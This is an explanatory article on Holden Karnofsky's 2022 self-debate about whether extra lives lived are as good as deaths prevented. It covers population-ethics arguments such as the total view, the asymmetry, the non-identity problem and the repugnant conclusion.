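# Karnofsky's debate with himself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented

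## The post, its two speakers and the question they argue over

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. One of its central questions is whether it is good to let a happy person exist who otherwise never would. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asks the more specific question of whether an extra life lived (a good life that would otherwise never have happened) is worth as much as a death prevented (an existing person saved from dying early).

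The answer affects how much it matters to reduce the risk of human extinction. If extra lives count for nothing, preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive today. If they count as much as deaths prevented, it is like saving everyone who could live after us, which is hundreds of quadrillions of people or far more by the estimates Karnofsky quotes. Many effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) take the larger figure and conclude that even a tiny cut in extinction risk deserves all the resources they can find. Karnofsky felt conflicted about that conclusion.

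Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation. He was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive when the post appeared. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. The podcast directory Chartable dates the audio version of the post to 29 March 2022, and *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* (2022), a blog post from the next day, discusses Karnofsky's post.

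The post is a dialogue between Utilitarian Holden (UH), who thinks extra lives matter enormously, and Non-Utilitarian Holden (NUH), who doubts it. Karnofsky had argued these points with himself, so he regarded neither speaker as a pure straw man. His wife reads NUH in the audio version.

### The series on future-proof ethics

The dialogue belongs to a series on what Karnofsky called "future-proof ethics", which means making decisions now that one could still be proud of after a great deal of moral progress, by society or by oneself. He starts from the bad record of common sense morality, which once accepted slavery and the execution of homosexuals, and he suspects that it still has blind spots today.

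Some readers objected that later moral views might be merely different from ours, or worse. Karnofsky replied that he meant decisions that would still look good if progress happened, whatever progress turns out to be, and that he was not proposing to guess what people will believe in two centuries and adopt it early. He later said in an interview that the title had confused people and that he regretted it (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*).

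The approach combines three ideas. Systemization means deriving moral judgments from a few well-examined principles instead of relying on intuition in each case. Sentientism means counting anyone or anything capable of pleasure and suffering, including farm animals and possible digital minds, as a person for ethical purposes. Thin utilitarianism is Karnofsky's minimal version of "the greatest good for the greatest number". It requires consistent weights between benefits. Saving a child from drowning may be worth twice or a hundred times as much as helping another child get an education, but there has to be some multiplier. Enough small benefits therefore outweigh any harm.

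Karnofsky intends thin utilitarianism for choices that most people regard as good but optional, such as where to donate. It leaves out much of what people associate with the full doctrine. It does not assume that well-being is only pleasure, and Karnofsky still follows his own rules against deceiving people and breaking his word.

UH is drawn to all this by the ideal of an "other-centered" ethics, which is based as far as possible on what other people need and want and as little as possible on the preferences of the person acting. He thinks anyone who takes that ideal seriously will arrive at some form of utilitarianism, and he relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to support this.

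### How beach days come to outweigh a death

UH carries over the claim that a modest benefit, given to enough people, can outweigh a tragedy. It comes from the previous dialogue, *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics* (2022), which Karnofsky published six weeks earlier. UH argues for it with a set of imaginary buttons, only one of which you can press.

1. One button gives Person 1 a relaxing day at the beach, and another gives Person 2 a few hours there. The full day is better. UH needs only the assumption that a larger benefit beats a smaller one when nothing else separates the two people.
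2. A third button gives nobody any beach time, but removes a 1-in-100-million risk that Person 2 will die senselessly in the prime of life. NUH wants to press it. UH points out that Person 2 would rather have the few hours. Roughly two and a half miles of driving carries the same risk of death, and people happily drive further than that to reach a beach. So the few hours are better than the safety. UH's support here is the "win-win" principle: if one option is better for somebody and worse for nobody, choose it.
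3. The last button gives a 1-in-100-million chance that 100 million people, all just like Person 1, each get a full beach day. UH claims that this is exactly as good as the certain day for Person 1. Suppose that none of the 100 million know which of them is Person 1. Under either button, each has a 1-in-100-million chance of a day at the beach. Philosophers call this device the veil of ignorance: judge a choice as people would if they did not know which position they were going to occupy.
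4. Now put the comparisons together. The gamble on 100 million beach days is as good as one certain day, which is better than a few hours, which are better than removing the risk of death. Both the gamble and the risk have a probability of 1 in 100 million. Take that probability away from both sides, and 100 million beach days outweigh one early death.

NUH responds to the driving example by suggesting that people may be irrational to run such risks for a pleasant afternoon. UH answers that a person who really believed this would hardly ever leave the house. NUH then changes the example from an early death to death by torture. UH replies that everyone runs some small risk of being kidnapped and tortured, and almost nobody takes every available precaution. A worse tragedy changes the number of beach days needed to outweigh it, but UH thinks some number is always enough.

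The last step of the argument is the most disputable, though NUH does not challenge it. The earlier steps compare only prospects, and nobody in them is certain to lose anything large. The comparison is between a person who actually dies and 100 million people who actually enjoy a day at the beach only once UH removes the shared probability. Someone who thinks that small pleasures never add up to a life could accept every earlier step and reject this one. But that position has an awkward consequence. If a single draw of lots decided both whether Person 2 was in danger and whether the 100 million could have their beach day, the objector would press the beach button before the draw, and would wish to have pressed the other one in the only case where the choice made any difference. Some people will find this easier to accept than UH's conclusion.

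In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky called the general result the "utility legions corollary": once something counts as a benefit, enough of it outweighs everything else. This explains why the two speakers spend most of the dialogue on whether extra lives are good at all, even though its title asks whether they are *as good as* deaths prevented. UH can argue for the weaker claim because even if an extra life had a thousandth of the value of a death prevented, 1,001 extra lives would outweigh one death prevented, and avoiding extinction could allow vastly more lives than that.

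### Three views about people who might never exist

In this example, zero on a scale of well-being marks a life no better for the person living it than never existing. Ann is alive and at level 8. Ben and Cleo may or may not be born.

| Change | Total view | Person-affecting view | NUH's neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann rises from 8 to 9 | Better: the sum goes from 8 to 9 | Better, because it is better for Ann | Better |
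| Ben is born at 7, and Ann stays at 8 | Better: the sum goes from 8 to 15 | Not better, because it is better for nobody | Neither better nor worse |
| Cleo is born at 9 instead of Ben at 7, and Ann stays at 8 | Better: the sum is 17 instead of 15 | Not better, because it is better for nobody | Better |

UH ends up adopting the total view, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives. On this view, an extra life can count for more than a death prevented. If an early death would cut the value of Ann's whole life from 8 to 4, saving her adds 4 to the sum, while Ben's birth adds 7.

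On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. By this reasoning, Ben gains nothing by being born, because if he had not been born, there would have been no Ben to miss out. The essay *It's good to create happy people*, which argues for the opposite conclusion, gives the view's slogan as "make people happy, not happy people."

NUH starts from the person-affecting idea that raising the odds of someone's existence does not benefit them. When questioned, he settles on the view that adding people with reasonably good lives makes the world neither better nor worse. This is not quite a person-affecting view, because for a fixed number of future people, NUH wants them to be better off even if that means different people are born (see the last row of the table).

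### The ground rules and the missing sequel

Karnofsky asks readers to take each thought experiment as he poses it. For example, he wants them to say whether they would prevent one early death or allow ten extra lives if they really had to choose, rather than reply that nobody ever has to choose or that one could find a way to do both. If one step of an argument seems wrong, he suggests pretending to accept it and seeing whether the rest is convincing. The purpose is to separate what a person values from what they believe about the world. This is a reasonable way to isolate a question, but a donor who uses it still has to consider the facts before deciding anything.

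The debate excludes decisions about having children. Almost at once, NUH asks whether people are obliged to have as many children as they can, and UH says no for several reasons. He thinks thin utilitarianism is for choices such as donations and careers, and he sees room for other values in decisions about one's own family. He also says that reproductive autonomy matters a great deal and that people have violated it in ugly ways in the past. Finally, he thinks it unclear whether having a child raises or lowers the number of people who will ever live, since that number depends mostly on things like the odds of extinction. These are good reasons to deny an obligation, but they don't show that a happy child's existence adds no value. UH's own case about extinction depends on the claim that happy lives do add value.

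Karnofsky also warns that the debate is uneven. He wrote this dialogue mainly to present UH's views and defend them against basic objections, and he promised that NUH would return with more sophisticated objections.

That has not happened. By July 2023 he had started another dialogue and still meant, in theory, to publish it, but he told Wiblin that "it might never happen or it might be a very long time." As of August 2026, the list of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, contained no such dialogue. The posts after March 2022 are about governance and then mostly about the risks of AI.

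Karnofsky's interview with Wiblin gives some idea of what a stronger NUH might have said. He said that the utilitarian worldview had moved him a long way from where he began, but that he was still "less than half into it". He doubted that even its firmest adherents live by it. Suppose you could stop an asteroid from destroying Cleveland for 35 cents, and that losing the city would make no difference to the long-run future. Strict utilitarians who believe that the 35 cents would do more good at an organization working on humanity's long-term prospects have to let the asteroid hit, but Karnofsky expected most of them to refuse.

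His main target was impartiality, the requirement to care equally about any two physically identical persons. If there is any chance that the universe is infinite, he argued, a donated dollar helps infinitely many people and harms infinitely many. You can list them as one person helped for every thousand harmed, or reorder the same people as a thousand helped for every one harmed. Neither ordering is more correct, so there are no totals to compare. He therefore said that total utilitarianism "can't work at all", a much harsher judgment on UH's chosen theory than anything NUH says in 2022. His objection applies to any adding up of benefits and harms across people, so it would cause the same trouble for a theory that counted only deaths prevented.

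### How the exchange runs

UH begins by imagining everyone who exists or ever could exist standing in one place, almost all of them merely possible people, and asks whom a donor should help. NUH declines to count the merely possible people. UH then argues that this neutrality leads to contradictions when populations differ in size, and that it makes extinction seem good because some future lives will be terrible. NUH admits to being confused, but responds with the very repugnant conclusion, which is that UH must prefer a world with a vast number of people in agony to a world of flourishing people, provided that the first world also contains enough lives barely worth living.

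UH concedes that this is strange, but replies that every available theory has some strange implication. He picks the total view, largely for its simplicity. NUH tries a middle position, in which extra happy lives are worth something but can never matter more than helping people who already exist. Anyone who accepts the beach-day argument has to reject that position, and from here NUH stops trying to build a theory of his own.

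UH's opponent ends the debate unconvinced, feeling "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative". He will keep funding things whose value hardly anyone disputes, such as preventing early deaths and improving education, and he sees no need for an overarching framework that would override those choices. UH thinks merely possible people probably belong in the moral circle and is willing to bet on it, though he admits that if he is wrong, his giving may do no good at all.

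*Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* takes the debate to show that any starting position has consequences that offend our intuitions. In his closing remarks, Karnofsky says that thinking the arguments over made some of UH's unusual views more convincing to him, but also made him less sure that having an other-centered, future-proof ethics is so important. If he had to allocate $1 billion based only on these arguments, he would put a chunk of it into reducing existential risk, though probably not the majority.

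## Can adding happy people be neither good nor bad?

The philosopher John Broome shows how naturally we treat extra lives as neutral with the example of a council deciding whether a safer road is worth the money. The council counts the people the road would save, but not their future children and grandchildren, although those descendants may enjoy far more well-being in total. Broome has argued for many years that neutrality is false, but Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, quotes him admitting that he still finds it intuitive.

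In the dialogue, UH gives three arguments for abandoning neutrality.

### Climate policy and the people it creates

Since NUH refuses to count merely possible people, UH asks whether he also ignores the victims of climate change 80 years from now, most of whom are not yet alive. NUH says no, because climate change affects how well their lives go, not whether they get to live. UH's answer can be set out in five steps:

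1. A large policy changes when people meet and conceive, and therefore which sperm fertilises which egg.
2. Over several generations these changes spread until the world with the policy and the world without it contain completely different people.
3. So the policy makes almost no future person better off. Someone born in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one.
4. The policy is still good because of how future people will live.
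5. So its goodness cannot consist in a benefit to some fixed set of people.

This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). NUH responds by falling back on his neutrality. He thinks it is better for better-off people to exist instead of worse-off ones, but not better for more people to exist. Parfit defended the first of these claims. The journal article *Possible People* quotes his "Same Number Quality Claim": if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the worse outcome is the one whose people have the lower quality of life.

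UH warns that this will be a tough position to hold, but nothing in the five steps counts against it. They show that one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone in particular, which is a claim about who exists, not how many. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) gives a reason to accept that claim without also accepting that adding happy people is good. He thinks well-being has value on the condition that somebody exists to have it, but it doesn't matter who. If a world has one person at level 5 and another at 3, replacing the second person with somebody new at 5 makes for a better world, because the people in it, whoever they are, fare better than the people in the original.

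A stricter philosopher could reject step 4 instead. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes a "narrow" view on which the present generation need not make sacrifices so that people with better lives exist in the future instead of different people with good lives. The present generation would have a complaint if it had to make the sacrifice, but the people with good lives would have no complaint if it didn't. Even on this view, climate policy could be required if a hotter world meant lives worse than non-existence, because the people living them would have a complaint.

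In Muehlhauser's interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, the philosopher gives an example that makes it hard to discount people who are not yet born. He imagines a choice between a health programme that protects toddlers alive today and one that protects a larger number of toddlers a few years from now. The choice might affect which toddlers exist later, but that seems a poor reason to help the smaller group. NUH can agree, since he cares how well future toddlers do. But real policies change how many people will exist as well as who they are, so he also needs a way to compare populations of different sizes.

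### Worlds A, B and C

UH's second argument uses three possible futures, which he scores out of 10 for quality of life.

| World | Who lives in it | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion people at 8 | 40 billion | 8 |
| B | 5 billion at 8.1 and 5 billion at 7 | 75.5 billion | 7.55 |
| C | 10 billion at 8 | 80 billion | 8 |

1. B is better than A. It has 5 billion people at 8.1 instead of 5 billion at 8, and by NUH's own account the other 5 billion are neutral.
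2. C is better than B. Half the population loses 0.1 and the other half gains 1.
3. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
4. But C is just A with twice as many people, so adding 5 billion good lives was not neutral.

It is hard to reject step 1 by appealing to inequality, because Karnofsky stipulates in a footnote that the scores already include people's reactions to inequality. The fortunate half of B therefore prefer their conditions to those in A even after taking their neighbours into account.

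NUH shares both intuitions and cannot find the mistake. He wonders whether extra people might be bad, but drops the idea when UH points out that extinction would then be wonderful. Philosophers have gone further, and their main views differ on which step fails.

| View | Is B better than A? | Is C better than B? | Is C better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average view | No, it is worse | Yes | No, they are equal |
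| Critical level between 7.1 and 8 | No, it is worse | Yes | Yes |
| Critical level above 8 | No, it is worse | Yes | No, it is worse |
| Incomparability | No, neither is better | Yes | No, neither is better |
| Ranking depends on the options, taken two at a time | Yes | Yes | No, neither is better |

The average view, on which the best world has the highest average well-being, ranks A and C equally, as NUH wants, but for a strange reason. The 5 billion people at 7 make B worse only because other people are doing better. And if everyone alive were in torment at −10, adding people in slightly milder torment at −9 would raise the average and so count as an improvement.

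On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above some level c, and the value of a world is the sum of each person's well-being minus c. World A then scores 40 − 5c (in billions) and B scores 75.5 − 10c, so B is worse than A if c is above 7.1. But C scores 80 − 10c, so it is better than A as long as c is below 8. Someone who sets the level at 7.5 can therefore reject UH's first step but must still accept his conclusion. To avoid the conclusion, NUH would have to say that adding a life at 8 out of 10 does not improve the world. If he set the level above 8, he would also have to welcome the extinction of a civilisation full of such lives. Broome also prefers a single neutral level, but thinks we do not yet know where it is. *On the survival of humanity* explains that he is therefore unsure whether the loss of future lives through extinction would be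 bad, though he is inclined to think so.

A third possibility is that worlds with different numbers of people are often incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. NUH needs something like this if he wants neutrality to cover a range of good lives. If a world with Ben at 7 and a world with Cleo at 9 were each exactly as good as a world with neither of them, then Ben's world and Cleo's would be equally good, and they aren't.

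Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can stop real gains and losses from making the world better or worse. In UH's worlds, this view implies that C is not better than A. But C is better than B, so if B were better than A, C would be too. B therefore cannot be better than A. So an improvement of 0.1 for each of 5 billion people no longer makes the world better, because some supposedly neutral people were added too. Frick replies that neutrality was never meant to leave other values unaffected. This is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the idea attractive. In the road example, the council assumed that it could ignore descendants and still be sure that saving lives was an improvement.

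### The paradox the example comes from

UH's example is a gentler version of Parfit's mere addition paradox, which compares three worlds, here renamed Small, Mixed and Level and given illustrative numbers. Small has 10 billion people at welfare level 8. Mixed has the same people at 8 and another 10 billion at 4. Level has everyone from Mixed at 6.5. Mixed seems no worse than Small, since the added people have worthwhile lives and make nobody else worse off. Level seems better than Mixed, with a higher total and no inequality. But Level also seems worse than Small, because everyone in it has a worse life than anyone in Small. These three judgments cannot all hold if the ranking is consistent.

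Giving up the last judgment has serious consequences, because addition and levelling can be repeated. Each round lowers the quality of life a little more, until an enormous population with lives barely worth living counts as better than Small, which is the repugnant conclusion. UH's worlds don't lead there, because World C is as good to live in as A, and repeating the steps produces only larger populations at 8. A person with a critical level of 5 can accept every step UH takes and still deny that lives barely worth living improve the world. The example is therefore a fair test of neutrality, because agreeing with UH doesn't require accepting the repugnant conclusion.

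Frick solves Parfit's paradox by letting the ranking of two worlds depend on what else is available. If the only options are Small and Mixed, the newcomers in Mixed have the best lives open to them, and nobody can complain. Once Level is also an option, the newcomers could have had 6.5 instead of 4, so Mixed becomes unjust. With all three worlds available, Frick ranks Small first, Level second and Mixed last.

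The same reasoning, applied to UH's worlds, would let NUH keep all his intuitions. He could prefer B in a choice between A and B, prefer C in a choice between B and C, and have no preference between A and C. If all three were available, he would rule out B, because its worse-off half could have had 8, and regard A and C as equally acceptable. But he would have to give up the principle that a third option nobody takes cannot change which of two outcomes is better, which Parfit thought obvious. Frick's approach is also easier to believe as an account of what we ought to choose than of which worlds are better. If chance determined which of the three worlds came about, there would be no set of options for the ranking to depend on.

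UH's first argument gives NUH another reply, which neither speaker notices. UH insisted that different histories contain different people. If so, nobody in A would exist in B, and there is no reason to treat the 5 billion people at 8.1 as the replacements for the people in A. If we match A's population with the other half of B instead, the change from A to B looks like a decline from 8 to 7.

Thomas's theory makes this precise for choices between two options. It gives full weight to people who exist either way, compares equal numbers of the rest, and ignores any surplus people whose lives are good on balance. Suppose A and B have nobody in common, and divide B's well-being in proportion to numbers. Then 5 billion of B's people account for 37.75 billion of its well-being, which is less than A's 40 billion, so A beats B. C also beats B, and A ties with C, so there is no contradiction. But if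 the first 5 billion people are the same in every world, B beats A by 40.5 billion to 40 billion, and C beats B, yet C still only ties with A. The argument is much stronger when the same people benefit, and UH has said that over long periods they won't be the same people.

### If bad lives count and good lives don't

UH next describes a dystopia that is about to arise in a distant corner of the galaxy, where the vast majority of people will wish they did not exist. NUH agrees that it would be enormously valuable to leave that corner empty. He is now committed to two claims, that preventing bad lives is good and that creating good lives is neutral. Philosophers call this pair of claims, which Jan Narveson first discussed in 1967, the asymmetry. UH argues that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable.

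1. Preventing a life worse than non-existence is good.
2. Creating a good life is neutral.
3. Every new life has some chance of being worse than non-existence.
4. So every new life is a risk with no possible gain, and extinction would be a great good because it would prevent all of them.
5. Extinction would not be a great good.
6. So good lives must have some value after all.

He then puts a number on that value. Suppose that humanity's survival would bring a 99% chance of a flourishing civilisation of 10^18 people and a 1% chance of an equally large dystopia. Let g be the value of one flourishing life and b the badness of one terrible life. If survival is no worse than extinction, then

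0.99 × 10^18 × g ≥ 0.01 × 10^18 × b, and so g ≥ b/99.

The value of a good life is therefore at least 1/99 of the badness of a terrible one, which UH rounds to 1%. This minimum depends on the risk of dystopia that NUH would accept. It rises to 1/9 if he would accept a 10% risk, and falls to about a millionth if he would accept only a one-in-a-million risk. UH also mentions that even a flourishing civilisation will contain some people who wish they had never existed, but his calculation omits them. If they were 1% of its population, the minimum would roughly double, from 1/99 to about 1/49.

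The calculation assumes that the value of future lives is the only reason to prevent extinction. But extinction might also kill everyone now alive, and, as the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued, much of what we do now, such as cancer research, would lose its point if nobody came after us. Frick thinks the interests of living people cannot fully explain why extinction would be bad, and cites a thought experiment by Jonathan Glover in which a drug makes everyone infertile but so happy that they don't mind being the last generation. Glover still thinks it would be wrong to take the drug.

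Frick's own explanation is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a species or a language. The right response to such things is to help them survive, which doesn't require wanting as many examples of them as possible. We can want Aboriginal culture to continue without wanting it to have as many members as possible. The philosopher James Lenman had objected that if having more white rhinos at one time would not make the world better, it is unclear why having more generations of them would. Frick answers that Lenman mistakes a reason to protect something for a reason to multiply it.

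These reasons for survival face a problem of scale. A 1% chance of 10^18 terrible lives is an expected 10^16, or more than a million for every person now alive. If good lives count for nothing, the interests of people alive today and the value of humanity's continuing would have to outweigh all that suffering. Frick accepts that our reason to preserve humanity gives way if future people's lives would not be worth living. So he and NUH need some way for good lives to make up for bad ones.

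Thomas offers one, using the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. The chance to rescue a stranger can justify risking your life without requiring you to. In Thomas's example, Adam represents the present generation. He can create either nobody or three people, Eve and Cain with good lives and Abel with a slightly bad one. The good lives do not require Adam to create anyone, but they may make it permissible to create all three despite Abel's bad life. Pummer defends a similar view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, on which happiness gives us a permitting reason to create lives and suffering gives us a requiring reason not to.

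On Thomas's theory, survival in the 99%/1% case is permissible as far as future lives are concerned if 0.99g is at least 0.01b. This is the same condition UH gives, but g now measures how much suffering a good life can offset, and a good life with no suffering to offset still gives nobody a reason to create it. Once the good lives have offset the bad ones, the interests of living people and the value of humanity can provide the reasons to favor survival. This is the best reply to UH's third argument, and it lets NUH oppose extinction without giving up neutrality about good lives. Oddly, though, a future of 10^18 people would give us no reason to act if all of them were happy, yet the same happiness would be enough to offset a great many terrible lives.

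### Can anyone explain the asymmetry?

NUH would be more plausible if there were an independent reason to expect good and bad lives to count so differently. Frick offers one by analogy with promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you can't keep, but no reason to make one just because you could keep it. Similarly, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is no reason to go. In both cases, you have a standard to meet only if you act. Frick thinks the same is true of creating a person. On his view, people's well-being matters because people matter, so we fail to meet the standard if we create a miserable person, but if we create nobody, there is no one whose happiness we have neglected.

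Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider this more plausible than earlier attempts but argue that it depends on a further asymmetry that Frick leaves unexplained. UH could use the promise analogy to develop this objection. Keeping a promise adds no value that would justify making it, but someone who thinks a happy life is good for the person living it will want to know why the same should be true of well-being.

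Another group of theories makes the rightness of an act depend on whether the agent actually performs it. On the simplest of these, an act is permissible if no alternative would be better for the people who actually exist. Creating a miserable child harms an actual person, whereas declining to create a happy child does not. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) show in *The Parent Trap* that this theory fails when there is a third option. In their example, Wilma will be at welfare level 10 if she stays childless. If she has a child without getting treatment for a genetic disease, she will be at 12 and the child at −1. If she gets the treatment, which is very burdensome for her, she will be at 2 and the child at 10.

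Staying childless turns out to be wrong, because Wilma would then be the only person who counted, and having the miserable child would have been better for her. Having the miserable child is also wrong, because treatment would have raised the total for the two of them from 11 to 12. Wilma's only permissible option is to have a happy child at a loss of 8 to herself, but under the asymmetry she was supposed to have no such duty. This problem affects the existing theories of this type, but Campbell and Kaczmarek say that rivals such as Frick's at least capture the basic intuition, whatever other problems they have.

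It is also unclear how widely people share that intuition. In two surveys by the economist Dean Spears, with 232 and 186 participants, about three-quarters said that a child's prospect of an especially happy life was an ethical reason to have the child. Only 12.5% and 15.1% gave the answers that the asymmetry predicts. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objects that participants had read about an undecided couple, for whom news that the child would be happy might have removed a worry. Participants also had no way to answer that happiness can offset reasons against having a child without being a reason in favour. In Spears's other surveys, which used a scale of quality of life, support peaked at roughly 47%. Aaron's objections make the three-quarters figure unreliable, but they do not show that most people accept the asymmetry, so NUH cannot assume that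 common sense is on his side.

### How much value the arguments give to an extra life

If UH is right and all the replies fail, the comparison of A and C shows that 5 billion extra lives at 8 make the world better, though perhaps only slightly. It doesn't show that lives at 4 do the same, since someone with a critical level of 5 can accept the whole argument. The third argument gives a minimum value, but only as a fraction of how bad a terrible life is, and only for the odds that NUH accepts. To turn that into an exchange rate between extra lives and deaths prevented, we would also need to know how a terrible life compares with an early death, which UH never says.

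## The total view, its repugnant conclusions and the refusal to pick a theory

NUH cannot fix the problems with his neutrality about extra lives, so he attacks UH's position. He asks UH to compare two worlds. World D has 10^18 flourishing people. World E has 10^18 people in terrible suffering and a larger number, N, of people whose lives are mediocre but worth living. If extra lives have value and that value adds up, E is better than D when N is large enough.

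On the total view, we can work out which N. Let a flourishing life have well-being h, a terrible life −s and a mediocre life e. D's total is 10^18 × h, and E's is N × e − 10^18 × s. E is therefore better if

N > 10^18 × (h + s) / e.

If h and s are both 8 and e is 0.01, N must be more than 1.6 × 10^21, or 1,600 mediocre lives for each person in torment. If e is 1, just over 16 mediocre lives for each person in torment are enough.

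Parfit's original repugnant conclusion is milder, because everyone in its enormous population has a life barely worth living and nobody has a bad one, while 10^18 people in World E have bad lives. The stronger claim is called the very repugnant conclusion, and Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) states it for any number of terrible lives, however terrible.

A critical level doesn't fully solve the problem. A level of c replaces e with e − c in the formula. If c is 5, lives at 0.01 can't make up for anyone's suffering, but enough lives at 5.01 can still outweigh the torment of 10^18 people.

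*Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* argues that no N is large enough, because only individuals suffer and nobody experiences the total. That is true, but nobody experiences a thousand people's combined agony either, and it still seems worse than one person's. A narrower claim would be that no amount of happiness can make up for terrible suffering. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why extinction would not be good, since any long future is likely to contain some terrible lives.

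### Why nobody has found Theory X

NUH hopes that a better theory will preserve all his intuitions. Parfit called this undiscovered theory Theory X. UH replies that philosophers have long looked for it and have instead proved theorems that strongly suggest it doesn't exist.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several of these. One of them, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), shows that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of the following conditions, given here in plain words:

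1. **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
2. **General non-extreme priority.** A slight loss to one person can be worth accepting if it turns enough lives that are barely worth living into excellent ones.
3. **Non-elitism.** It can be worth making one well-off person slightly worse off to bring enough worse-off people up to the same level.
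4. **Weak non-sadism.** There is some number of sufficiently bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
5. **Weak quality addition.** Some group of excellent lives is at least as good to add as some group of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The total view satisfies the first four conditions and fails the fifth, which is NUH's complaint about World E. The average view and critical-level views fail the fourth. The theorem proves that the conditions conflict but doesn't settle which one to give up. It also assumes a single consistent ranking of populations, which Frick denies by letting the ranking of two worlds depend on the other options.

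Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, proves a related result in a few lines. The sadistic conclusion is that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. The average view implies it. If ten people are at 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it to about 1.8. Here is Sakamoto's argument with illustrative numbers:

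1. Start with ten people at 10. Suppose that adding one person at zero would not make things worse if the original ten gained enough, say by rising to 12.
2. To avoid the sadistic conclusion, adding people just above zero must never be worse than adding people just below it, whatever the size of each group. If tiny changes in well-being can't cause sudden jumps in value, adding a million people at zero must then be exactly as good as adding one.
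3. So ten people at 12 and a million at zero are at least as good as the original ten at 10.
4. Sharing out the same total equally doesn't make things worse. Everyone now has about 0.00012.
5. So roughly a million people at, say, 0.0002 are better than ten people at 10. Adding more people at zero in step 2 makes the final level as low as we like, which is the repugnant conclusion.

Sakamoto avoids both conclusions by giving up step 1. His formula adds two numbers. One rises with people's well-being but never passes a ceiling. The other is a geometric mean, which is zero if anyone's well-being is zero or below. If the ceiling is 1, ten people at 10 score more than 10. With an eleventh person at zero, the score can't exceed 1, however much the other ten gain. Sakamoto himself doesn't consider this an acceptable solution.

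### How bad is the repugnant conclusion?

Some philosophers think the search for Theory X gave one intuition too much influence. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement with 29 signatories, including Broome. The signatories agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of the field. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagreed about their reasons.

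One of those reasons is that rival theories don't really avoid the repugnant conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that the average view implies something very similar once enough other people exist. Suppose a million people already exist, all with welfare of zero. Adding ten people at 10 raises the average to about 0.0001, but adding a thousand people at 1 raises it to about 0.001, so adding the thousand is better on the average view. If the existing million are miserable, adding many people with bad lives can be better on this view than adding a few with good ones.

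This supports UH's claim that every theory has some strange implication. But the joint statement concerns the ordinary repugnant conclusion. A person could agree that many small goods add up to a large one and still deny that they make up for the torment in World E.

### UH's reasons for choosing the total view

UH gives three reasons for choosing the total view despite World E, beginning with its simplicity. He expects any theory on which extinction is neither the best nor the worst thing imaginable to need complicated parts with no obvious motivation, whereas the total view just counts everyone. But "maximise the average" is equally simple, and UH doesn't accept it. Simplicity can only help to choose between theories that have passed some other test, which in this debate is intuition. The total view also requires a zero point, above which a life is worth living. Some of the signatories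 to the joint statement doubt that we can say what makes a life worth living without first deciding which populations are better.

He also distrusts our reaction to World E, because we can't picture how many mediocre lives it contains. Zuber and colleagues list other reasons for distrust: we may imagine ourselves in each population and prefer the one we would like to live in, we are bad at adding up small amounts, and we may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one.

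The problem with large numbers is less serious than UH suggests, because the total view gives the same answer when we shrink both worlds. Dividing both populations by 10^18 leaves one person at 8 in the first world, and one person at −8 with 17 people at 1 in the second. The total view prefers the second, by 9 to 8. The ordinary repugnant conclusion also has small versions, such as Sakamoto's example, where the total view prefers 101 people at 1 to ten people at 10. Anyone who still objects to these small cases isn't confused by the numbers, though they may be underrating a life at 1. UH is also selective, since his argument against the asymmetry relied on the intuition that the extinction of a civilisation of 10^18 people would not be good, and that number is just as hard to picture.

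UH's last argument is about gratitude. Imagine learning that someone made a costly effort to save your ancestors a thousand years ago. UH argues that since you are glad to exist, your existence is part of the good that person did. The example is persuasive partly because the rescuer prevented deaths, which NUH already values. Suppose instead that your ancestors met only because a war drove them from their homes. You could be just as glad to be alive without thinking that this counts in favour of the war. UH can reply that your existence was one good effect of a terrible event, but NUH disputes that it was a good effect at all. Being glad to exist shows that your life is good for you, but not that the world would have been worse without you, since you would not have been there to miss anything.

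### What if extra lives count for less and less?

NUH then suggests a compromise in which extra happy lives might be worth something, but matter less after a certain point, or can never matter more than helping people who already exist. For example, if each extra life were worth 99% as much as the one before, no number of them could together be worth more than 100 times the first.

UH objects that this breaks the rule behind the beach-day argument, which is that benefits have consistent weights. The billionth person gets as much out of life as the first. If a donor cares less about the billionth, that is a fact about the donor, which an other-centered ethics is supposed to ignore.

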